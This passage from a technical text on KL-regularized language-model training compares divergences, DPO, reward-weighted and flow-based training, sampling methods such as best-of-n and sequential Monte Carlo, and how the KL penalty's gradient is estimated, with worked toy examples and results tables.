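$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = q_i - \pi_i.$$

Inverse probability scaling counters collapse by dividing each reward by the policy's current probability of the output. It follows the same equation up to a constant factor, with $q_i$ proportional to the reward, so it is forward-KL matching to a target that does not depend on the reference model.

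The equation also shows why forward KL is better than reverse KL at recovering lost replies. Suppose two correct replies should have probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, but training has pushed the second down to 0.001. The forward-KL update raises the second reply's logit at a rate of about 0.23. The reverse-KL rate is only about 0.006 because it is scaled by the reply's current probability. However, the forward-KL update is noisy, because its whole signal comes from the one sample in a thousand that contains the second reply, which gets a weight of about 230.

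### Other divergences

Go and colleagues extended the method to every $f$-divergence, a family defined by a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\right)\right],$$

plus a term for any replies that the target rules out. They proved that the gradient always has the form of a policy gradient,

$$-\nabla D_f(\pi\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[-f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(x)\right].$$

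Changing the divergence therefore changes only the factor $-f'(\pi/q)$, which acts as a pseudo-reward. The table shows this factor for three kinds of reply, after subtracting a constant so that the factor for KL and Jensen–Shannon is zero when the policy and target give a reply the same probability.

| Divergence | Reply 100 times too rare | Reply 100 times too common | Reply the target rules out |
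|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | 4.6 | −4.6 | $-\infty$ |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

Forward KL can produce enormous weights for replies that the model gives far less probability than the target does, and reverse KL can produce unlimited penalties for replies that have zero probability under the target. Total variation uses only whether a reply's probability is too high or too low, not by how much. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, limits the penalty for replies that are too likely and gives a slowly growing bonus to those that are not likely enough.

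Go and colleagues compared these four divergences on thirteen tasks, including reducing gender bias and writing code that compiles. No divergence was best on every task, but Jensen–Shannon often struck a good balance between meeting the goal and keeping variety. It frequently beat forward KL even when they measured success by forward KL. This suggests that noisy weights were a larger problem than the choice of optimum, since no method could score better on that measure than a perfect optimizer of forward KL. The differences persisted as model size grew from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

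### Reward-weighted supervised training

For the tilted optimum, minimizing forward KL becomes ordinary supervised training with weights. Only one term of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ depends on the policy, and substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into it gives

$$-\sum_x\pi^*(x)\log\pi(x) = -\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\log\pi(x)\right].$$

A developer can sample replies from the reference model, score them, and train the policy to imitate them with weights of $e^{r/\beta}$. Fan (2026) describes this in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* as the forward-KL projection of the tilted optimum, meaning the closest policy to it that the network can represent. (With many prompts, the factor $1/Z$ differs from prompt to prompt, and leaving it out gives more weight to prompts with a large $Z$.)

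With right-or-wrong rewards and $\beta$ close to zero, the procedure amounts to keeping only the correct replies. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this common method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, minimizes forward KL to the filtered model. It wastes many samples on hard problems, and the policy can overfit to the fixed pool of replies that the method reuses.

The weights work well only if the samples cover the target. Fan measures coverage with the effective sample size,

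$$\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of sample $j$. It equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and falls toward 1 when a single sample dominates. In the four-reply example, 100 samples from the reference model are worth about 75 at $\beta=1$, 31 at $\beta=0.5$, 3 at $\beta=0.25$ and 1 at $\beta=0.1$. Missing D, as a batch of 100 often does, would be lucky here because D is worthless, but the same thing happens when the rare reply is the only correct solution to a hard problem.

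Fan argues that this makes a supervised warm-up practically unavoidable, and demonstrates the problem by training Qwen3-4B on math questions. Under the original settings, the program could read an answer from only 0.6% of replies. On 99.2% of prompts, every sampled reply got the same reward, so comparing replies gave no signal. After Fan turned off the model's thinking mode and doubled the token limit to 2,048, 84.6% of replies had a readable answer, and the share of prompts without a signal fell to 60.2%. Both runs had the same starting weights and training budget. The experiment shows that bad samples can stop training whatever the algorithm, but it isn't direct evidence that a warm-up is needed, because Fan fixed the problem by changing the generation settings.

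Reward-weighted training and KL-regularized reinforcement learning have the same target distribution but minimize different divergences. Reward-weighted training minimizes forward KL, while maximizing $J$ minimizes reverse KL, so the two methods can end at different policies if the network can't represent the target. Fan incorrectly treats both as the same forward-KL projection, though their updates also differed in Fan's own experiments. When the samples stayed close to the reference model, the GRPO and reward-weighted updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would mean identical directions. Without that anchoring, the similarity ranged from −0.48 to 0.44.

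The methods differed little in accuracy. The original Qwen3-4B solved 83 of 256 math problems. Training with GRPO raised this to 97, supervised training on answers to 100, and a reward-weighted method that also learned from a larger model to 106. Fan calculates a confidence interval of −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points for the gap between the reward-weighted model and the best standard method, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

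### Direct preference optimization

DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the tilted optimum from human comparisons alone. It starts by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\log Z.$$

The last term is intractable, but it is the same for every reply to a prompt. Under the standard model of human choices, the probability that people prefer $x$ to $y$ is $\sigma(r(x)-r(y))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Subtracting the two rewards removes $Z$:

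$$P(x\text{ preferred to }y) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right).$$

DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy to make the recorded human choices as likely as possible. It needs no new samples during training. In the four-reply example at $\beta=1$, the tilted optimum gives B a probability of 0.470 and A a probability of 0.346, compared with 0.30 and 0.60 under the reference model. The log-ratios are 0.45 for B and −0.55 for A. Their difference is 1, which equals the difference in reward, so the formula predicts that people will prefer B over A 73% of the time.

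The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is the tilted optimum if there are unlimited comparisons of every pair of replies, the choice model is correct and the network is flexible enough. With finite data, the two can differ.

One problem is false certainty. Suppose ten people compare A and B, and seven choose B. The best fit sets the difference inside $\sigma$ to $\log(7/3)\approx0.85$. If all ten choose B, or if only one person compares the pair, a larger difference always fits better, so the loss pushes the odds of B over A toward infinity. This happens at every $\beta$, so $\beta$ no longer limits the policy's movement as it should. In practice, only early stopping and parameters shared between replies keep the odds finite.

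The other difficulty is missing comparisons. The DPO loss depends only on replies in the dataset, and D will rarely appear there if the replies came from the reference model. Suppose the data cover every pair among A, B and C but never include D. A policy that divides the probabilities of A, B and C in the tilted optimum by ten and gives D the remaining 90% fits the data exactly as well as the optimum. Reinforcement learning would at least sample D and apply the KL penalty to it. DPO never samples from the policy, so its loss doesn't correct this shift. The chi-squared term that Huang and colleagues add to DPO discourages such large increases in probability for replies that the data do cover.

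### Trajectory balance

Flow-based training makes $Z$ a quantity to learn instead of canceling it. The name comes from picturing probability as water that starts at the prompt and divides at each token until it reaches the finished replies. At the tilted optimum, every reply satisfies

$$\log Z + \log\pi(x) = \log\pi_0(x) + \frac{r(x)}{\beta}.$$

The trajectory balance loss is the squared difference between $\log Z + \log \pi(x)$ and $\log \pi_0(x) + r(x)/\beta$, with a trainable estimate in place of $\log Z$ for each prompt. If the loss is zero for every reply, the policy $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, and since its probabilities sum to one, it must be the tilted optimum.

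For the four replies at $\beta=1$, the correct $\log Z$ is 0.55. When the policy equals the reference model, the left side is larger than the right by 0.55 for A, and smaller by 0.45 for B and C and by 1.45 for D. Training therefore lowers A's probability and raises the others, with D's raised most per sample.

The samples can come from any model that covers the replies, without importance weights, so developers can reuse old samples or search for rare ones. If the current policy supplies the samples, however, the average gradient of the loss is

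$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^*(x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(x)\right] = 2\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

This is the same direction as in KL-regularized reinforcement learning, and the estimate of $\log Z$ acts only as a baseline. Trajectory balance therefore doesn't avoid reverse KL by itself.

*FlowRL* (2025) applies flow balancing to mathematics and code. It argues that reinforcement-learning methods such as PPO and GRPO concentrate on the dominant ways to earn reward and neglect valid but less common reasoning. On math benchmarks, it reports average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, and it also reports consistent gains on code. More varied reasoning might explain these gains, but the gains don't measure variety. The contrast between matching a distribution and maximizing reward is sharpest when the baseline has no KL penalty, because a baseline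 with a KL penalty has its own target distribution.

### Filtered targets in theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues measured accuracy and variety together. Their target is the filtered model, the reference model with its wrong answers removed. Reverse KL to it is infinite, so they use $\alpha$-divergences, which move from forward KL at $\alpha=0$ toward reverse KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The pseudo-reward is

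$$\left(\frac{q(x)}{\pi(x)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,$$

with an upper limit of 10 to control noise. A wrong answer always gets −1. A right answer that the policy produces 100 times too rarely gets the maximum of 10 at $\alpha=0$, 9 at $\alpha=0.5$, 0.58 at $\alpha=0.9$ and 0.005 at $\alpha=0.999$. Near $\alpha=1$, all right answers get almost the same reward however rare they are, and the method becomes ordinary reward maximization.

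Computing $q$ requires the reference model's success rate on each problem. The algorithm estimates it from the same four samples per problem that it trains on. Estimating it beforehand from 128 samples brought no clear benefit.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover and Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs automatically. Training used about 10,000 theorems, and testing used 200 others, with 256 attempts at each theorem. The last column shows how much the proofs varied in the known results they relied on, measured by entropy.

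| Method | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Variety of results used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO with $\beta=0.1$ | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| ReMax (another reward-maximizing method) | 69.6% | 84.5% | 2.92 |
| Filtered target, $\alpha=0.25$ | 62.1% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
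| Filtered target, $\alpha=0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| Filtered target, $\alpha=0.995$ | 72.0% | 82.5% | 2.59 |

Reward maximization without a penalty made the model much more reliable but reduced the number of theorems it could solve. With 16 attempts per theorem, the model without this training solved more theorems than the GRPO-trained model, which produced 16 identical proofs for one theorem. Lowering $\alpha$ reduced accuracy on a single attempt but increased coverage.

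Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that the target is often narrow, because here all correct answers earn the same reward. But judging by the table, the KL penalty accounts for much of the preserved diversity. GRPO with $\beta=0.1$ also minimizes a reverse KL, and it solved only three fewer theorems within 256 attempts than the best filtered-target run. That run solved four more of the 200 theorems than the untrained model.

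Results at individual values of $\alpha$ also look noisy. At $\alpha=0.96$ the model solved 69.7% of problems on one attempt and 86.0% within 256 attempts, which would be close to the best result on both measures, but at $\alpha=0.97$ the share solved within 256 attempts dropped to 81.5%. All the results come from one model and one task, and values of $\alpha$ at or below about 0.5 were unstable without the limit on the pseudo-reward.

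On the first attempt, the filtered model would solve every theorem that the reference model can prove at all, which is at least 86.5% of these theorems, while the best policy solved 72%. Because no policy came close to the filtered model, the differences between values of $\alpha$ could reflect the path that training takes as much as the policy it would eventually reach. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by raising $\alpha$ gradually during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at the high value throughout, that would show that the path matters.

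## Sampling from the target without training

Trained policies often do not reach their target distribution, so a bad result can come from the target or from the training. Sampling methods help separate these causes by drawing replies from the reference model and filtering or reweighting them to approximate the tilted optimum, without changing the model's weights.

### Rejection sampling

The optimality coin from control as inference already describes an exact method. Draw a reply from the reference model, keep it with probability $e^{(r(x)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, and otherwise try again. The replies that survive follow the tilted optimum exactly. The average number of draws per accepted reply is

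$$\frac{e^{r_{\max}/\beta}}{Z},$$

which is also the largest value that $\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)$ takes for any reply. The largest log-ratio is at least the average log-ratio, so rejection sampling needs at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ draws on average, where KL means $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)$. For the four replies:

| $\beta$ | Chance of keeping a draw | Average draws needed | $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
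| 1 | 23.5% | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 14 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.7% | 58 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 100 | 98 |

At $\beta=0.1$, nearly all of the work goes into finding D, the worthless reply.

The method also requires an upper bound on the reward. If a developer who has never seen D assumes that the maximum is 1, the procedure keeps D every time it appears, just as it keeps B and C. The result is an exact sample from the tilted optimum for a reward capped at 1. At $\beta=0.25$, D gets 2.4% of the probability instead of 57.7%. The mistake would help here, but if D were the only correct solution to a hard problem, it would make the procedure return that solution less often.

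### Best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ replies, always finishes after $n$ draws and needs neither $\beta$ nor a bound on the reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution when all rewards differ:

$$\pi^{(n)}(x) = F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the probability that one draw scores no higher than $x$, and $F^-(x)$ is the probability that it scores lower. The formula subtracts the probability that all $n$ draws score below $r(x)$ from the probability that they all score at most $r(x)$.

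If repeated draws are very unlikely, we can treat $F$ as a continuous rank $u$ between 0 and 1. The winner's rank has density $nu^{n-1}$, and its KL from the reference model is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log(nu^{n-1})\,du = \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$ this is about 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL, though many earlier papers treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely replies, the KL cannot exceed $\log2\approx0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. They also prove that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely reply. The formula is therefore reliable for long, open-ended text, where $\delta$ is small, but not for short answers.

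In the four-reply example, the true KL of best-of-16 is 1.06. Its average reward is 1.15, which the tilted optimum reaches at $\beta\approx0.39$:

| Method | A | B | C | D | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.0003 | 0.655 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 1.06 |
| Tilted optimum | 0.081 | 0.530 | 0.159 | 0.230 | 0.95 |

Best-of-16 and the tilted optimum have the same average reward, so the difference between their KLs, 0.11, is also the KL from best-of-16 to the tilted optimum. Best-of-16 gives a good reply 85% of the time and the tilted optimum 69%. Best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking of the rewards, so its output would be the same if the reward model gave D a score of 200. This limits the damage from extreme scores but doesn't prevent reward hacking, since best-of-100 returns D 63% of the time.

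### When best-of-n matches the tilted optimum

Best-of-$n$ multiplies a reply's probability by roughly $nF(x)^{n-1}$, while tilting multiplies it by $e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$. The two agree if $F^{n-1}$ is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for continuous rewards, the two methods agree only when the reward's distance below its maximum follows an exponential distribution, with mean $\beta(n-1)$ in the notation used here. They can still be close for other reward distributions. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-16 raises the reward by 1.77 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.92 for the tilted optimum at a KL of 1.84.

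Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) give a more general result in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. They consider a model that draws each of $m$ tokens independently and a reward that adds up over tokens. They let $n$ grow as $e^{m\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed KL per token, and compare best-of-$n$ with the tilted optimum for the same KL budget. As $m$ grows, the KL between the two distributions divided by $m$ goes to zero, so the total KL can still grow, but only more slowly than $m$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to Markov chains.

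The required $n$ quickly becomes impractical as replies get longer. At 0.01 nats per token, a reply of 200 tokens needs about 7 draws, and one of 2,000 tokens needs about 485 million. The theorem therefore seems a weak explanation for why best-of-$n$ works well with small $n$. The numerical checks by Yang and colleagues are more relevant. With random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the KL between the two methods stayed below 0.01 for every $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5.

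### Sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling and best-of-$n$ both finish every reply before judging it, even if the opening was already hopeless. Sequential Monte Carlo works on many partial replies at once, dropping unpromising ones and copying promising ones. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use a learned "twist function" $\psi(s)$ to judge a prefix $s$. The ideal twist is $e^{V(s)/\beta}$, the exponentiated soft value. The algorithm keeps $K$ partial replies and repeats three steps:

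1. Add a token $a$ to each prefix $s$, sampled from a proposal distribution $q(a\mid s)$, which can be the reference model.
2. Give each extended prefix the weight
$$w=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}\cdot\frac{\psi(sa)}{\psi(s)}.$$
3. Draw $K$ prefixes from the current set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

At the last token, the true weight $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ replaces $\psi(sa)$, so bad twists make the algorithm less efficient but don't change the distribution it approaches as $K$ grows.

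In the two-token version of the four replies, the ideal twists at $\beta=1$ are 1.57 for the prefix $u$ and 3.19 for $v$. If ten draws from the reference model give nine $u$ and one $v$, the total weight is $9\times1.57+3.19\approx17.3$. Each of the ten new places therefore goes to $v$ with probability $3.19/17.3\approx0.184$, which equals the probability of $v$ under the tilted optimum.

The twists can also improve the proposal. If the twists are ideal and $q(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\psi(sa)$, samples from $q$ follow the tilted optimum and resampling is unnecessary.

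Learning the twists involves training, although the language model stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues raise the twist on prefixes of approximate target samples and lower it on prefixes that the current twists favor too much. This minimizes a forward KL at every prefix length. They chose this objective to make the algorithm less likely to discard a prefix that could still lead to a good reply.

One test of the method used a 33-million-parameter story model to produce text to which a classifier assigned a toxicity probability above 99%. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws for this. Weighting complete stories from the reference model usually failed because none of them met the threshold. Resampling with learned twists gave nearly exact samples once $K$ was large enough, and the twisted proposal did so with a $K$ orders of magnitude smaller.

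### Measuring the distance to the target

Rearranging the earlier identity for $J$ gives any policy's distance from the tilted optimum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\log Z-\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}.$$

We can estimate $J(\pi)$ from the policy's own samples, so only $\log Z$ is missing. Sequential Monte Carlo estimates $Z$ by averaging the weights at each step and multiplying the averages. This estimate, $\hat Z$, is correct on average, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $\log \hat Z$ is a lower bound on $\log Z$.

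An upper bound on $\log Z$ requires one exact sample from the target. Zhao and colleagues place this sample among the $K$ replies, keep it through every resampling step, and compute the estimate in the same way. The average logarithm of the estimate is then at least $\log Z$.

In the simplest case, the sampler draws one complete reply without resampling, so at $\beta=1$, $\log\hat Z$ is the reward of that reply. Its average is 0.410 over the reference model and 0.697 over the tilted optimum, which bound the true $\log Z$ of 0.550 from below and above. The gap of 0.287 equals, up to rounding, the sum of the KLs between the two distributions in both directions. Both bounds approach $\log Z$ as $K$ increases, so a small gap shows that the sampler is close to the target.

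Getting the exact sample is the main obstacle. Rejection sampling can provide one if the target isn't too rare, and some tasks allow a shortcut. To study filling in missing text, the researchers let the model write 15 tokens and then 10 more, which makes the original 15 an exact sample of what could have come before those 10. This shortcut isn't available with a learned reward model. With only the lower bound on $\log Z$, a developer can prove that a policy is far from the target but not that it is close.

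Zhao and colleagues used the bounds to evaluate trained policies as well as twisted proposals. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, minimizes reverse KL to the target, while the distributional policy gradient is the forward-KL method that Khalifa and colleagues used. Each cell shows the reverse KL and then the forward KL, in nats:

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Missing text |
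|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Twisted proposal | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |

On toxic stories, PPO has the best reverse KL and the worst forward KL, as its objective would suggest. On the other two tasks, the distributional policy gradient beats PPO even in reverse KL, the divergence that PPO minimizes. The optimizer therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of divergence. The models were small and the texts short, and similar measurements would be much harder for large chat models.

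### Agents with closed weights

Sampling also works when a developer can use a model only through a paid API. Agentic Monte Carlo handles this case by applying sequential Monte Carlo to whole agent runs. Hwang and colleagues trained a smaller open model as the value function, using runs sampled from the closed model, and then used this value function to guide 15 parallel runs. The table shows average scores for shopping (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and crafting (TextCraft).

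| Task and model | One run | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over a single run comes from having 15 runs to choose from. Guidance usually adds a smaller gain, but it hurt GPT-5.1 on TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suspect that this strong model's runs were too similar to train the value function well, so the value function discarded some good runs.

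The scores are for the highest-reward run of the 15, so they measure how well the method searches, not the quality of a typical draw from the tilted optimum. On SciWorld, the method overtook a GRPO-trained model with the same 3-billion-parameter starting point when the method used 25 runs. Two things complicate this comparison. Choosing the best of 25 runs requires access to the reward at the time of use, and the GRPO scores came from another paper.

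On SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini with Agentic Monte Carlo cost \$0.06 per task and beat GPT-5.1 with best-of-15, which cost \$0.18. But GPT-4.1-mini also beat GPT-5.1 there when both used plain best-of-15, so the win can't be credited to Agentic Monte Carlo alone.

### Power sampling has a different target

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) use no reward and sample from the base model's power distribution, which is proportional to $\pi_0(x)^\alpha$, with $\alpha=4$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that this distribution is the KL-regularized optimum when the reward is the model's own log-probability. As in the calculation for typicality bias, the reward adds $1/\beta$ to the prior's exponent, so $\alpha=1+1/\beta$, and $\alpha=4$ corresponds to $\beta=1/3$.

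This target favors replies that already have high probability under the model, whether they are right or wrong. In the four-reply example, it gives the poor reply A a probability of 94%. Power sampling can only help when the model's more likely replies are also better.

Sampling from the power distribution also differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that begins with a guess 60% of the time and a plan 40% of the time. If the plan always leads to one answer and the guess leads to either of two answers equally often, the complete replies have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With $\alpha=4$, sampling from the power distribution produces the plan 61% of the time, while sampling at the corresponding low temperature produces it only 16%.

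To approximate the power distribution, Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It picks a random position in the current reply, rewrites everything after it, and accepts the new version $x'$ with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{\pi_0(x')^\alpha\,q(x\mid x')}{\pi_0(x)^\alpha\,q(x'\mid x)}\right),$$

where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. Only ratios appear, so the algorithm never needs $Z$. If it redrew whole replies from the reference model in the four-reply example, it would always accept a move from B to A but accept the reverse move only one time in eight. The same algorithm could target the tilted optimum. With rewrites drawn from the reference model, the acceptance probability would simply be $\min(1,e^{(r(x')-r(x))/\beta})$.

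For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the accuracies on a single attempt were:

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of the gain on mathematics. Power sampling's advantage over GRPO is clearer when the model attempts each problem repeatedly. On MATH500, power sampling eventually solved as many problems as the base model, while GRPO leveled off earlier.

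The gains from these samplers seem to come from picking likely replies rather than from matching the power distribution, so they do not show that this distribution is a good target. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, find that such samplers don't converge to it within realistic amounts of computation, and that best-of-$n$ with suitable grading largely reproduces their gains. They also fine-tuned a model to match the power distribution much more closely, but the gains were noisy and depended on the model and task.

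*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also separates the sampler from training. With 3-billion-parameter models, sharpening at inference time could compete with reinforcement learning on task rewards, but reinforcement learning with the model's own likelihood as the reward was highly unstable. The likelihood-reward training had no KL penalty ($\beta=0$), which made the single most likely reply its optimum and may have contributed to the instability.

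### Paying per reply or paying once

Training takes a lot of compute up front, but each reply then needs only one draw, whereas sampling methods take extra compute for every reply. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Scalable Power Sampling* reports reducing latency more than tenfold with a different algorithm. Ten passes of GRPO over 10,000 prompts, with eight replies each, generate 800,000 replies. At Karan and Du's estimate, power sampling would generate the equivalent of 800,000 extra replies after about 100,000 user prompts, leaving aside the compute for GRPO's gradient updates. Training would therefore soon take less total compute for a popular assistant, but power sampling would take less for a researcher with only a few hundred hard problems.

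The distance to the target matters even more. Both rejection sampling and best-of-$n$ need at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ draws to reach a given KL from the reference model: 8 draws for 2 nats, 22,000 for 10 nats and about $5\times10^{21}$ for 50 nats, a distance within the range of Bai and colleagues' training runs. Good twists can greatly reduce the number of draws, but they require training.

With sampling, a developer can change $\beta$ or correct the reward between one reply and the next, whereas a trained policy needs another training run. Developers can also combine sampling with training. According to Beirami and colleagues, the developers of Llama 2 trained a model to imitate best-of-$n$ replies. If the imitation were perfect, the model would match best-of-$n$ sampling with one draw per reply instead of $n$.

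## How the KL penalty is estimated and where its gradient goes wrong

Training on $J$ requires the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ at every step. Like $Z$, this KL is a sum over too many replies to compute exactly. Splitting it into one KL per token helps only partly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

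Each inner KL is a sum over the vocabulary, which a program can compute, though this takes extra memory. But the outer average runs over every prefix the policy could write, so developers estimate the KL from the replies that the policy samples during training. A good estimate of the KL does not guarantee a good estimate of its gradient, and several widely used training programs compute the gradient incorrectly.

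### Estimating the KL from one sample

The simplest estimate is the log-ratio of the sampled reply,

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

Its average over the policy's samples is the KL by definition, which makes it an unbiased estimate. Single values can be negative, although the KL itself never is. The researcher John Schulman described two alternatives in a blog post:

$$k_2=\tfrac12\Big(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\Big)^2,\qquad k_3=\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi(x)}-1-\log\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi(x)}.$$

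$k_3$ equals $k_1$ plus the term $\pi_0/\pi-1$. That term averages to zero over the policy's samples if the policy gives every reply some probability, so $k_3$ is also unbiased. $k_3$ is never negative. $k_2$ is biased but accurate when the two models are close.

In the earlier yes-or-no example, the reference model gives each answer half the time, the policy says "yes" 90% of the time, and the KL is 0.368.

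| Sampled answer | Probability under the policy | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| no | 0.1 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |

People usually prefer $k_3$ for its lower variance, an advantage that is large near the reference model but can disappear further away. In this example, the standard deviation is 0.67 for $k_3$ and 0.66 for $k_1$. If the policy produced "yes" only 55% of the time, the standard deviations would be 0.0007 for $k_3$ and 0.10 for $k_1$.

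### The missing term

Let $K(x)$ be any of these estimates. The policy affects the average of $K$ in two ways, because it determines both the value of $K(x)$ and how often each $x$ occurs. The product rule, together with $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, gives

$$\nabla\sum_x\pi(x)K(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\nabla K(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[K(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)].$$

The first term is the path-wise derivative and the second is the score-function term. For an unbiased $K$, their sum is the correct gradient of the KL.

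Training code usually produces only one of the two gradient terms. If developers add $K$ to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled replies as fixed and returns the first term. If they subtract $K$ from the reward, the code treats $K$ as a constant and the policy gradient gives the second term. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) identified adding $K$ to the loss as a bug in open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

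To compare the placements, let $z$ be the log-odds of "yes" in the example. The derivative of $\log\pi(\text{yes})$ with respect to $z$ is 0.1, and that of $\log\pi(\text{no})$ is −0.9. A positive gradient in the table means the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model.

| Placement | Average gradient for one choice | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$, which is correct | 0.198 |
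| $k_1$ in the loss | zero | 0 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)-\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | −0.202 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | 0.400 |

Putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the correct KL gradient on average, because the path-wise term it omits, $\nabla\log\pi$, averages to zero and leaves only the score-function term. Differentiating $k_1$ in the loss keeps only the path-wise term, so it adds noise but no penalty on average. InstructGPT subtracted $k_1$ from the reward.

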